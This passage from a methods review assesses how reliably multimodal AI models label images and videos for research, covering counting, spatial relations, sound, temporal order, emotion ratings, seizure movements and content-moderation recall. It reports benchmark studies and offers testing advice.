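Here q is the question, f gives the model's probabilities, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Zhang calls an item insensitive if the value is below 0.05. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a drop in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 78% gives a value of about 0.05.

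Six open-weight models, the newest of them Qwen3-VL 8B, were insensitive on 40% to 97% of items, depending on the model and benchmark. Different models tended to be insensitive on the same items. Blurring the whole image nearly always changed the probabilities, so the models do use the image in some way.

Zhang then tested whether the models' vision encoders had picked up the blur. On 83 insensitive items, a simple classifier that read only the output of a model's vision encoder could tell the blurred image from the original 72 to 79% of the time. The model's top answer changed on only 2 to 11% of the same items. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the change but the language model's answers don't reflect it.

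The test does not fully support that conclusion. A blurred dog usually still looks like a dog, so a careful person would also give the same answer for both images. The classifier detects blur, not whether the answer has become uncertain. Most insensitive answers were also right. With Qwen3-VL on POPE, the error rate was 10.5% in the least sensitive fifth of the items and zero in the most sensitive fifth. The pattern reversed on MMVP, a test of basic visual features, where the error rate was 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive. A stable answer is therefore a reason to check an item, at least on questions about whether an object is present. Erasing the object is a better test than blurring it because erasing it changes the right answer.

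*Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that a model can detect something and still leave it out of its answer. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions such as "What color is the car?" about 457 COCO photographs, each showing several objects that the question could refer to. The models gave a single answer at least 95.8% of the time. When told to list the candidates first, GPT-5.4-mini still chose just one in 54.7% of cases. This fell to 9.2% when the prompt made it inspect marked candidates and judge whether only one fitted before deciding.

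The original question didn't ask the models to report ambiguity, and some people would also pick the nearest car. But a codebook that asks for "the colour of the car" doesn't ask for ambiguity to be reported either. In a survey of car colours from street photographs, the model would record one car per picture without noting that there were others.

### Counting without a usual answer

Counting the blocks in a pile tests perception with little help from expectation, because piles have no usual number of blocks. One of the 22 tasks in BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles, asks for the number of blocks in a three-dimensional stack. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the best model scored 20.5% and people scored 100%. The models tested included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which are about a year old, so newer ones may do better. Some blocks are hidden, which makes the task harder than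 counting separate objects.

Larger counts also lead to more errors in ordinary-looking pictures. On the altered images of Alzahrani and colleagues, accuracy was 69% when the correct count was two and 20% when it was seven or more. Expectation and weak counting both contribute to this drop. On the unaltered images, accuracy did not decline with the count, because the models could give the usual number.

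Current models can reliably count small numbers of ordinary things. They are less reliable at estimating the size of a crowd or the number of cars in a car park, because there is no usual number and the count often exceeds seven. Broad bands such as "under 10" and "10 to 50" would absorb small miscounts.

### Left and right

Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR) is a common test of spatial relations. Each item pairs a photograph with a caption such as "the cup is left of the plate", and the model answers whether the caption is true. The captions cover 66 relations, including above, below, in front of and behind. *HalluPrism* (2026) adds a useful check by swapping the relation in the caption and testing whether the answer changes when it should.

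Dai and colleagues tested five models on 100 VSR items, with and without a prompt that made the model describe the layout before answering. The prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 43 points but left the other four unchanged or slightly worse, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another. Gemini must have scored 57% or below without the prompt, which is close to guessing on true-or-false questions. That seems surprisingly low for such a strong model, but the researchers limited answers to 700 tokens, which may have cut off some of its replies before the verdict.

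The items mix left and right with easier relations, so this result doesn't give an error rate for left and right alone. But together with GPT-5's near-chance answers on swapped camera positions, described earlier, it is enough reason to test any label that depends on telling left from right. An insurer that sorts photographs by whether a car is damaged on the left or the right would need such a test, and its codebook would have to specify whether "left" means the car's left or the viewer's.

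### Small objects

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, five models counted the elements of altered logos correctly 17.6% of the time on shoes and 0.4% of the time on cars. The logo takes up much less of the picture on cars, which may explain part of the gap. The newest models in this comparison date from 2025.

Size may not be the whole explanation, because the car and shoe logos also belong to different brands and have different elements. Enlarging the images from 384 to 1,152 pixels made little difference, but enlarging an image doesn't add detail. Removing the background raised average accuracy across all tasks from 17% to 38%, which suggests that cropping helps, partly by removing context that shapes what the model expects. Models don't reliably crop on their own. When OpenAI's o4-mini had tools for cropping and zooming, it used them on only 30% of the questions.

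People also miss small things. Neuhaus and Hein found that COCO's annotators had overlooked people in the background and a thin strip of carrot in a salad. A model that correctly reports such an object may be marked wrong. To count brand logos in street photographs, it would be sensible to crop the signs and vehicles first, then have people check a sample of the crops at full size.

### Negated labels

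A model can get a label such as "no helmet" wrong by failing to notice that the helmet is missing or by misinterpreting the "no" in the question. The tests described above mainly measure the first kind of error, and models do poorly whenever the scene suggests that the object should be there. In the test that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest commercial models covered here, models reported a missing part as present about two-thirds of the time. They also did badly when the correct count was zero.

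The 2025 study found that a yes-or-no question can make this worse. It asked the five models questions about the altered pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" for a five-legged animal. They correctly answered "no" only 25% of the time, though all of them had answered perfectly on the originals.

These results don't distinguish a failure to see from a failure to understand the word "no". A researcher can avoid the problem with "no" by asking "Is this person wearing a helmet?" and reversing the answer in the script, but this doesn't fix a failure to see. Nearly everyone on a building site wears a helmet, and the scene itself suggests one, so a safety audit would tend to miss the bareheaded workers it is meant to find. Its test set should include plenty of bareheaded people on building sites, since bareheaded people elsewhere are much easier to label.

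### When the larger model does worse

Using a larger model usually helps with weak perception. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for exceptions in *On the Limits of Scale*. They gave 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks to 19 open-weight models from four families. Within each family, they compared every smaller model with every larger one on each kind of question, and recorded each case where the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly.

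They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), and the larger model was ahead in 74.8%. Questions about several images at once were the most affected. Qwen3-VL 4B scored 84% on reassembling a picture from pieces, while the 30B version, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, scored 60%. All four model families had at least one case on reasoning across several views of a scene. In Alibaba's own tests of Qwen3-VL, accuracy on the counting benchmark CountBench fell from 88.4% with 2 billion parameters to 80.5% with 8 billion.

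Wrong reference labels could make a larger model appear to fail where a smaller one succeeds. Three of the researchers therefore checked 127 questions that showed this pattern. By majority vote, they judged that 84.3% were real errors by the larger model and 15.7% had a bad or ambiguous label. GPT-5.4 had judged a larger sample of 1,300 and found label problems in only 2.6%.

The human check showed that most of the errors were real, but many of the 375 cases may still be due to chance. Only 35.5% were statistically significant, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. When Saxena and colleagues compared just the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one led by at least five questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed or reversed about three-quarters of the cases, partly because the smaller models got worse.

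Model size is thus a reasonable first guide to performance, but it doesn't replace a test on the task itself. For example, someone matching photographs of the same damaged car from different angles should also try the small model, which may perform better as well as cost less.

### Errors that differ between groups of people

None of the error rates above is broken down by the skin tone, gender or home region of the people in the pictures, so the averages can hide large differences between groups. For example, if 90% of a collection's photographs come from one group, and a model errs on 4% of those and 20% of the rest, its overall error rate is 5.6%. *CounterCount* has only 35 image pairs of humans, which is far too few to reveal such a gap, and they concern things like the number of fingers on a hand.

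Errors that are more common for one group than another do the most harm when the researcher wants to compare those groups. Suppose half of the men and half of the women in a set of advertisements are smiling, and a model misses 5% of the men's smiles and 15% of the women's. With no other errors, its labels would show 47.5% of the men and 42.5% of the women smiling, a difference caused entirely by the model's errors.

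Measuring this requires a test set with enough people from each group. A researcher needs about 430 photographs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. People, ideally those in the photographs, should assign the groups rather than the labelling model, because LLaVA-NeXT and the human annotators often disagreed about "pale skin".

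## What a model uses when it labels a video

A model that labels a photograph receives the whole picture. With a video, someone first has to decide which parts of the file to pass on. A transcript keeps the words and drops the pictures, and a set of still frames does the reverse. Pipal and colleagues call this choice the input representation and write the label as

$$\hat{Y} = f(R(X))$$

where X is the original video, R is the procedure that turns it into an input, f is the model with its prompt, and Ŷ is the label. The annotator is thus the combination of f and R. Two researchers who use the same model and codebook can get different labels for the same videos if one supplies transcripts and the other supplies frames.

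When a label is wrong, three questions help to find the cause:

- Does the input keep the information that the codebook asks about?
- Does the model use that information?
- If the evidence is split between speech, pictures and on-screen text, does the model combine them?

In the invented clip about the swimming pool, none of the sixteen frames showed the "subscribe" button, so a better model would have made the same error with those frames. Giving the model more frames would help. The Gemma 4 models that reported no music in any news video had received the soundtrack, so the models caused the error, and correcting it requires a different model.

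### The same videos in nine forms

Pipal and colleagues gave six open-weight models the same videos in up to nine forms and kept the codebook instructions constant. They used 603 TikTok news videos, 400 videos from the video-sharing site BitChute (half of them hateful, according to human annotators) and 650 clips from English-language sitcoms (half of them sarcastic).

| Input | What the model receives |
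|---|---|
| Metadata only | Caption, hashtags and outlet for news; show, speaker and preceding dialogue for sitcoms |
| Transcript | Speech, transcribed by the speech recogniser Whisper |
| Extracted text | The transcript plus the text on screen |
| Human transcript | Speech, transcribed by people (sitcoms only) |
| Description | A description that the same model wrote from the frames and sound |
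| Frames and audio | Sixteen still images and separate sound clips |
| Native video | One file with the first 120 seconds, from which the model's own software takes sixteen frames |
| Full video | The original file, with the model's default sampling |
| Text and video | Extracted text, frames and audio in one call |

Seven of the news variables mainly concern a story's subject or what viewers are asked to do. The six models' macro-F1 on these variables ranged from 0.70 to 0.77 with native video and from 0.52 to 0.80 with extracted text. The two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3-Omni did better with extracted text, while Qwen2.5-Omni, Nemotron-3 Nano Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5 did better with native video. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have wrongly concluded that the other five also did better with the same input.

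Text can do so well here because news outlets often repeat the story in the voice-over, the on-screen headline and the footage. Whisper may also transcribe German more accurately than the multimodal models. Their transcripts of German news clips had median word error rates of 37% to 77%, measured against Whisper's transcripts, compared with 5% to 11% on English sitcom clips, measured against human transcripts. Some of the German differences may be Whisper's mistakes.

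In a subsample of 150 news videos, Gemma 4 12B scored 0.67 using only metadata (the caption, hashtags and outlet), and 0.80 once it had the extracted text. A score of 0.67 on these questions is therefore not evidence that a model processed the video.

Researchers can often predict from the codebook which input will work. One question covers whether a journalist is visible and what kind of footage the video uses, and frames and audio beat extracted text on it by 0.36 on average. The advantage was 0.12 on whether people other than the journalist speak, which a transcript doesn't record. But some differences would have been hard to predict. On the same 400 BitChute videos, all six models were best at recognising videos about Black people when they had the extracted text, with or without the video. Five of the six were best at recognising videos about Jewish people from a video input, although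 the two definitions differed only in the group they named. Only 47 of the videos are labelled as being about Jewish people, so that result is less certain.

No type of input, including the original video file, was consistently best. Across 78 combinations of model and question, extracted text gave the best results in 16, native video in 15, and frames and audio in 14. Both Qwen models also failed to process most of the BitChute video files and apparently most of the news files. Doubling the frames from 16 to 32 changed the average news score by at most 0.01, and cutting them to 4 lowered it by up to 0.04. This suggests that a few frames are enough for questions about a story's topic, but it doesn't show that they are enough for questions about brief events.

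Pipal and colleagues added several of these comparisons after seeing interim results and describe them as exploratory. All six models fit on a single data-centre GPU, so larger commercial models may behave differently. Even so, the results are a good reason to try two or three plausible inputs on a human-labelled sample before labelling a whole collection.

### Sound that a model receives but does not use

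A simple test of whether a model uses a video's sound is to remove the sound and change nothing else. If the labels stay the same, either the model doesn't use the sound for that question or the sound repeats what the frames already show.

How much a model relies on sound can depend on the question. Removing the soundtrack lowered macro-F1 on hate by 0.10 to 0.21 in all six models. On sarcasm, it lowered macro-F1 by 0.16 for Gemma 4 E4B and by less for two others. On the seven news variables, both Gemma models' scores changed by 0.01 or less, while Nemotron's fell by 0.07 and MiniCPM-o's by 0.05.

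The hate results show that the Gemma models can use a soundtrack. The models also transcribe English speech well, with a median of 11 errors per 100 words on sitcom clips. But when Pipal and colleagues played them the first 30 seconds of each news video and asked whether there was music, they answered "yes" for at most 3% of the clips, while Nemotron did for 27%. Human coders had heard music in 72% of the full videos, though in some the music may start after the first 30 seconds. A second software library produced nearly the same results, so a bug in the first is unlikely to be the cause. The models may have been trained mainly on speech, but the study doesn't test this.

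In an early version of the transcription test, Gemma 4 12B seemed unable to transcribe many clips when given a generic prompt, but the problem disappeared with the wording Google recommends. It therefore makes sense to try the developer's recommended prompt before rejecting a model. Even if a model accepts audio, it needs a separate test for each kind of sound in the codebook, such as applause or gunshots.

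### Supplying everything at once

Giving a model both text and pictures rarely helped, even though the two lead to different mistakes. Pipal and colleagues compared the combined input with the better of the two inputs alone in 36 cases. The median difference was −0.003, and the combination was ahead by 0.02 or more in only five cases. On the seven news variables, Gemma 4 12B scored 0.80 with extracted text, 0.75 with frames and audio, and 0.75 with all of these combined.

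A perfect chooser, which takes the correct label whenever either input produces it, would add a median of 0.07 to the better input's score. This is an upper limit on what a model could gain, and it is probably far too high because most of the questions have yes-or-no answers. When two yes-or-no labels disagree, one of them must be right, even if both are partly guesswork. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would reach 96% with a perfect chooser.

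### Answers that need no video

Removing the pictures as well as the sound shows how well a model can answer from the question alone. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (Lee, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 multiple-choice questions from Video-MME, a common video benchmark, once with the original video and once with a black screen. Sixteen open-weight models also answered with a single frame and with the frames in random order. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

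| Model | Black screen | One frame | Shuffled frames | Original video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 2B | 29.5% | 38.0% | 50.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.7% | 48.8% | 52.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.3% | 42.5% | 57.2% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 35.1% | 44.3% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B (compressed) | 37.7% | 48.2% | 62.5% | 70.3% |

InternVL2 2B and Qwen3-VL 8B have almost the same accuracy on the original videos. But the video adds 22 points to InternVL2's score and only 11 to Qwen3-VL's, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a model depends on the video. Surprisingly, Qwen3-VL scored below the older Qwen2.5-VL, though the test set-up may not have suited it.

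On another benchmark, LLaVA-Video correctly answered 86% of the questions about scene changes when shown only a black screen, because the wording made the right option easy to guess. The wording of codebook questions usually reveals less, but the caption and hashtags in the prompt can also reveal the answer. Anyone labelling videos can check for this by running a few hundred of them with a black screen in place of the frames and seeing how much the score drops.

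A model that guesses correctly on a black screen may still use the video when it has one, so testing whether it guesses even then requires a video that contradicts the expected answer. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, rearranged cooking videos so that, for example, someone serves the dish before cooking it. They asked models which action came first, which came last, or what the full order was. They also asked these questions about ten seconds of black frames and about unrelated videos, where the right response was that the video was blank or the action absent.

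| | Reordered | Blank | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 9.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5% | 56.8% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 16.0% | 14.9% | 19.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 17.2% | 18.1% | 20.5% |

When the models were wrong, they chose the usual cooking order rather than the order shown in the video 56% to 70% of the time, compared with 2.6% for people. Models make the same kind of error with images when they count four legs on a three-legged chair.

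Real collections contain few black or scrambled videos, so these results don't measure error rates in ordinary annotation. The unrelated videos are closer to practice, since most large collections include items that the codebook doesn't fit. Results on the unrelated videos resemble those on discarded computer hardware, where models assigned unfamiliar parts to a listed class instead of answering "none". Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the others, but all the models in this comparison are at least a generation old.

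A false statement in the prompt can also override the video. Sethuraman and colleagues told models that a video expert had observed something untrue, such as a wooden bowl where the bowl was glass, and asked whether the claim was true. People rejected 89.6% of these claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%. The other ten models rejected between 25.5% and 48.1%, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. The test included no true claims for comparison, so the models may just tend to answer "yes". Either way, it is risky to include an uploader's description in the prompt without checking how the labels change when it is removed.

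### The order of events and the movement of the camera

In Lee's test on Video-MME, putting shuffled frames back in order raised accuracy by at most 7.8 points, and by less than 3.5 for most models. This suggests that good scores on the benchmark are weak evidence that a model can follow a sequence. Lee's stronger conclusion, that no current model uses the order of events, goes too far. A gain of 7.8 points is not negligible, many of the questions can be answered without knowing the order, and the models received only one frame every four seconds.

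Sethuraman and colleagues tested this more directly by altering videos of everyday activities. They changed either the picture, for example by inserting an object or changing a colour, or the timing, for example by shuffling frames or removing several seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of the picture changes and 30.6% of the timing changes. Qwen3-VL 235B detected 68.4% and 3.1%, and people detected 93% and 97%.

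In one reversed video, a melted candle grew back to full height, and a model still described it as melting. Models may fail to report cuts as strange because edited videos are full of them, but that can't explain errors on reversed videos. Anyone using a model to label whether a person is entering or leaving a building, or whether a queue is growing or shrinking, should test it on both directions.

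Camera movement was even harder for the models. The researchers made synthetic videos of static scenes in which the view zoomed in or out, panned left or right, or tilted up or down. People named the movement correctly 98% of the time. Eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, and random guessing among the six options would score 16.7%. On this evidence, these models are not reliable enough to count zooms or pans in films.

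These two failures seem to have different causes, at least in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Sethuraman and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors at several stages. A classifier using the vision encoder's output could tell forward from reversed video 73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell from 68% in an early layer of the language model to 51% in a later one, so information about direction enters the model but is hard to recover by the time it writes an answer. Classifiers for four kinds of camera movement never got above 39%, with guessing at 25%, so the encoder probably captured little of the movement. A better prompt might help with direction but is unlikely to help with camera movement.

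Models are also less accurate when the evidence is spread over several frames. In one test, researchers cut a still image into quarters and showed them either one after another, as a four-frame video, or together in a grid. The questions required information from more than one quarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% on the sequence and 76% on the grid, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 4% and 48%, and people scored 84% and 96%. Joining a few frames into a single image, as Zhang and Fu did for the emotion clips, may therefore be worth trying when a label depends on comparing them, but it makes each frame smaller, which is a problem if the details matter.

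### Emotion in the laboratory and in parliament

The tests above use deliberately odd videos. Measuring emotional intensity, which researchers call arousal, is a more ordinary task, and a transcript can't replace the video for it. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) compared human ratings of the same parliamentary speeches made from transcripts and from video. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 for whether a speech was positive or negative, but at only 0.12 for arousal.

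Licht then asked models to rate arousal in two collections. One has short clips of actors speaking one of two fixed sentences with a given emotion. The other has speeches from Question Time in the Canadian House of Commons, where the speaker may not face the camera and other people may be talking. To get scores finer than whole numbers, Licht averaged the points on the scale, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gives "3" a probability of 60% and "4" 40%, the score is 3.4.

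The table gives the models' correlations with average human ratings. The models were given no example videos, and their reasoning was switched off or set to its minimum. The last row gives the estimated reliability of the human averages, which is roughly how well a second panel of similar people would agree with the first.

| | Actors in a laboratory | Parliamentary speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 0.70 | 0.41 |
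| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Human reliability | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The models come close to the level of a human panel on the actors but reach about half that level on the parliamentary speeches. Human raters agreed with each other more on the speeches than on the actors, so the speeches were not simply too ambiguous to rate. The speeches vary less in intensity, which lowers correlations, but by the standard formula this would reduce a correlation of 0.70 only to about 0.64.

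Masking the background and cleaning up the sound did not reliably help, so noise does not fully explain the poor results on real recordings. Giving the models five example videos and having them reason raised the best correlation on parliamentary recordings to only 0.46. The models rated whether a speech was positive or negative better from the transcript than from the video, and human raters also agreed more closely when they worked from transcripts. Good results on acted clips are weak evidence that a model will label real recordings reliably.

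Licht also compared the errors for men and women, using prompts with three example videos. Compared with human ratings, most models overstated women's arousal relative to men's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for the actors and 0.03 for the politicians, although Qwen2.5-Omni 7B erred in the opposite direction for the politicians. Licht's main significance test treats 120 random resamples of the data as separate observations, which makes even tiny gaps look certain. An alternative analysis that accounts for repeated clips of the same actor finds a significant gap for two of the five models. These results justify checking for bias before comparing men's and women's speeches, but they aren't enough to predict its size.

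### Exact timing and fine movement

Some codebooks require annotators to record when something happens as well as whether it happens. In neuroscience, for example, researchers label each second of a recording with what a mouse is doing. *Rodent-Bench* (Heap, Casado Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three commercial models from 2025 could divide such videos into segments, each with a start time, an end time and a behaviour. Its main score is 0 when a model's labels are unrelated to the human ones and 1 when they match perfectly.

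Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with its strongest results on grooming, but it was close to chance on freezing and scratching. Qwen-VL-Max was no better than chance overall, and it sometimes stopped halfway through a segment, which left a file that a program couldn't read. Heap and colleagues conclude that none of the models is good enough to assist with this work.

For comparison, a network trained specifically to detect scratching found 97.6% of it in new videos, with a precision of 96.9%. The recordings clearly contain enough information to identify scratching, although that network learned from many labelled examples. Heap and colleagues have no scores for human annotators on these videos.

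The task design may account for part of the failure. The grooming videos last about a minute on average and the scratching videos 20 minutes, so length could matter as much as behaviour. The prompt also requires times in minutes and seconds, but some episodes of freezing last less than a second, so no model could have recorded them accurately in that format. Cutting long recordings into short clips and asking one question about each is a sensible alternative.

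Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Pathologic Movements?*, used models to label 90 hospital recordings of epileptic seizures from 29 patients. Three epilepsy specialists had already labeled each recording for 20 features, such as a bent arm or a blank stare. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second pieces, sampled at two frames per second, and asked the models a plainly worded question about each feature. InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL judged the visual features, and a separate audio model judged the sounds. If a model answered "yes" for any piece, the researchers counted the feature as present in the whole recording.

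They compared the visual results with those of two conventional video networks they had trained separately for each feature. The best multimodal result had a higher F1 on 13 of 18 features.

| Feature | Best trained network (F1) | Best multimodal result (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bent arm | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Seizure occurs during sleep | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Straightened arm | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Closed eyes | 0.41 | 0.52 |
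| Face twitching | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Limbs moving out of step | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Full-body shaking | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Eye blinking | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The multimodal models did well on postures and settings visible in a single frame, but badly on small or rapid movements.

The 13 wins overstate how well the vision-language models did, however. InternVL3.5 won on face twitching by answering "yes" for every recording, which gives an F1 of 0.55 because 38% of the recordings have the feature. The trained networks were also weak baselines. On closed eyes, the better one scored 0.41, below the 0.42 that answering "yes" every time would have scored. The counting rule makes such results more likely because a single false "yes" marks the whole recording as having the feature. A model that is wrong on 10% of the pieces without a feature would wrongly mark 47% of recordings made up of six such pieces.

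Some of the wins also depended on preparing the recordings first. For pulling movements of the face, cropping the video to the patient's face raised InternVL3.5's F1 from 0.29 to 0.52, while the better of the two trained networks scored 0.46. Cropping, drawing the patient's joints onto the frames or cleaning the sound improved the results on ten of the 20 features. These steps need no training on labelled seizures, so they are worth trying on other videos where the important part of the picture is small.

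The low frame rate is a likely cause of the failures on blinking and shaking. At two frames per second, a blink can easily fall between frames, and a limb that shakes several times a second can seem to move slowly or not at all. But the trained networks did better at the same frame rate, so the multimodal models probably also missed evidence in the frames they received. A researcher could separate the two causes by giving the same models short clips at a much higher frame rate.

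Training on seizure videos helps, as training on videos of scratching mice did. *Seizure-Semiology-Suite (S3)* (2026), a collection of 438 seizure videos with more than 35,000 labels, reports that fine-tuning on such recordings improved models substantially. Those results don't apply to off-the-shelf models, but they suggest that general-purpose models could get better at labeling fine movements.

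## Missed positives and their effect on estimates

A model that overlooks an eye blink misses a positive, while one that reports face twitching in every recording produces false positives. Both errors lower accuracy equally, and for a rare class accuracy is a poor measure of either. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 videos break a platform's rule and three models each mislabel 890 videos. All three have an accuracy of 91.1%, regardless of how many of their errors are missed violations and how many are false positives.

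| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 800 | 445 | 100 |
| Harmless videos flagged | 90 | 445 | 790 |
| Recall | 20% | 55.5% | 90% |
| Precision | 69% | 55.5% | 53% |
| Reported share of violations | 2.9% | 10.0% | 16.9% |

The true share is 10%. Model B's total is exactly right because its misses and false alarms cancel out, although almost half of the videos it flags are harmless. B is therefore the best choice for someone who wants only a total. A moderator who wants to find the violations would prefer C, if people can check the 1,690 videos it flags.

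The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless videos that a model flags. For model A it is 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. Recall and the false-alarm rate together determine the share of all videos a model flags at any true prevalence.

### Sexually suggestive videos on TikTok

Model A closely resembles a real result from Chen and colleagues, who tested several models on 1,515 TikTok videos, 737 of which counted as sexually suggestive under the company's guidelines. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from precision, recall and the make-up of the test set.

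| Model | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 91.7% | 13.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 94.9% | 20.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 40.2% | 1.9% |
| TikTok's adapted model | 96.5% | 22.1% | 0.8% |
| TikTok's adapted model, guidelines split into 17 questions | 91.8% | 47.5% | 4.0% |

The off-the-shelf models were nearly always right when they flagged a video, but they missed most of the suggestive ones. (GPT-5's figures are a little uncertain, because its reported accuracy of 73.4% is higher than the 70% that its precision and recall imply.)

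Even the high precision depends on the share of violations in the test set, which is about half. If only 10% of the videos were violations, Qwen2.5-VL's precision would fall from 95% to about 69%, and it would label 2.9% of the videos as violations.

Splitting the guidelines more than doubled recall but raised the false-alarm rate about fivefold. Because one "yes" is enough to flag a video, a false-alarm rate of 0.24% per question would produce a combined rate of 4% if the errors were independent. If 10% of videos were violations, the split version would give an estimate of 8.4%, much closer than the 2.9% from both the unsplit version and Qwen2.5-VL. But if 1% were violations, only about one in nine of the videos the split version flagged would be a violation.

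TikTok had trained this model further on 920,000 examples from its platform, so an off-the-shelf model may gain less from split guidelines. Chen and colleagues work for TikTok, which has an interest in showing that its system beats the alternatives. They raised their model's recall to 64.6% by giving it worked examples, but didn't test GPT-5 or Qwen2.5-VL with such examples.

Recall also depended on the question. GPT-5 found 73.9% of poor-quality videos and 55.1% of clickbait. Evidence of a sexual violation often takes up a small part of a single frame, which may explain some of the difference.

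### Unusual events and violent scenes

Recall was even lower in surveillance footage. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, label whether one- to three-second clips showed anomalous human behaviour. The clips came from two test collections, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. The researchers tried 13 prompts, 12 of them written by ChatGPT and Gemini models.

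When the prompt didn't list the anomalies to look for, recall was at most 18% and precision at least 82%. When the prompt named the anomalies, such as fighting or theft, the best recall rose to 53% on ShanghaiTech and 34% on CHAD.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the model can see the anomalies but lacks information about what to look for, which explains part of the problem. The shorter instructions asked for anything unusual or unsafe, without specifying what the datasets' creators counted as anomalous. Running is normal in a park, for example, but may be suspicious in a restricted area. Even with the best prompts that included a list, the model missed almost half of the anomalous clips in one collection and two-thirds in the other. Some of those clips may contain very little evidence, because a clip counted as anomalous if it had even one anomalous frame.

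The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the list. On three-second ShanghaiTech clips, two prompts written by the same ChatGPT model, both including the list, gave recalls of 8.9% for the longer prompt and 53.3% for the shorter one. Anyone who measures a model's recall therefore needs to measure it again after rewriting the prompt.

Violent scenes gave a very different result. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) tested models on 799 clips, mostly from films, web videos and news, of which 499 were violent. Given the frames and soundtrack, Qwen3-Omni reached an F1 of 0.968, compared with 0.77 for labelling every clip violent.

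Mokhtari and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately for these clips, but the F1 of 0.968 limits both. Recall must be at least 93.8%, even if precision is perfect, and the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 11%. At the upper limit, about 11 in 12 alerts would be false in footage where 1% of clips are violent, so the F1 alone isn't enough to judge whether the model would be a useful filter there.

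Several differences could explain why one model missed most anomalies and the other found nearly all the violence. The violent clips came with sound, and the prompt named six kinds of violence. Most of the clips were also clear cases. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the dataset's labels and agreed with them on 95 of the 97 clips where he or she reached a decision. The surveillance clips were short and often ambiguous, and a small model labelled them. The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters most.

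### Labels that models give too often

On other tasks, models err in the opposite direction. Pipal and colleagues compared the share of videos each model marked as positive with the share people marked as positive. The table gives the median error across their six models, in percentage points, for two kinds of input.

| Label | Share according to people | Error with extracted text | Error with native video |
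|---|---|---|---|
| Negative news | 33% | +23 | +26 |
| Conflict | 33% | +1 | +16 |
| Prompt to interact on TikTok | 24% | +28 | +3 |
| Other people's voices | 25% | +19 | +26 |
| Hate | 50% | +14 | +9 |
| Sarcasm | 50% | +35 | +31 |
| Music | 69% | −66 | −43 |

With native video, the typical model would report negative news in 59% of the videos instead of 33%. Music is the only label in the table that the models missed more often than they over-reported. The models' totals for conflict were almost right with text input but far too high with video, while the reverse was true of prompts to interact.

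Many estimates had large errors even with the most accurate input. For each model and each of 11 yes-or-no labels, Pipal and colleagues chose the input with the highest macro-F1. Of the resulting 66 estimates, 45% differed from the share of positives in the human labels by more than 10 percentage points, and 21% by more than 20. The samples deliberately contain many positives, so these errors don't predict how far off an estimate would be for a whole platform, where the labels are often rarer.

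A broad definition can cause over-reporting. In the violent-video study, a language model first marked 715 lines of speech under a definition of "threat" that included giving orders. Many of these lines were ordinary commands in film dialogue. After the researchers limited the definition to threats of violence, the model marked 129.

Different models can also err in opposite directions under the same rule. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a study at Pinterest, compared current models with a trained but non-expert human reviewer, using experts' labels as the reference. On one policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points higher than the reviewer's and its false-alarm rate 3.3 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points lower and its false-alarm rate 2.7 points lower. If a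 platform switched from one of these models to the other, the reported share of violations could jump even if the content had not changed.

### Correcting a reported share

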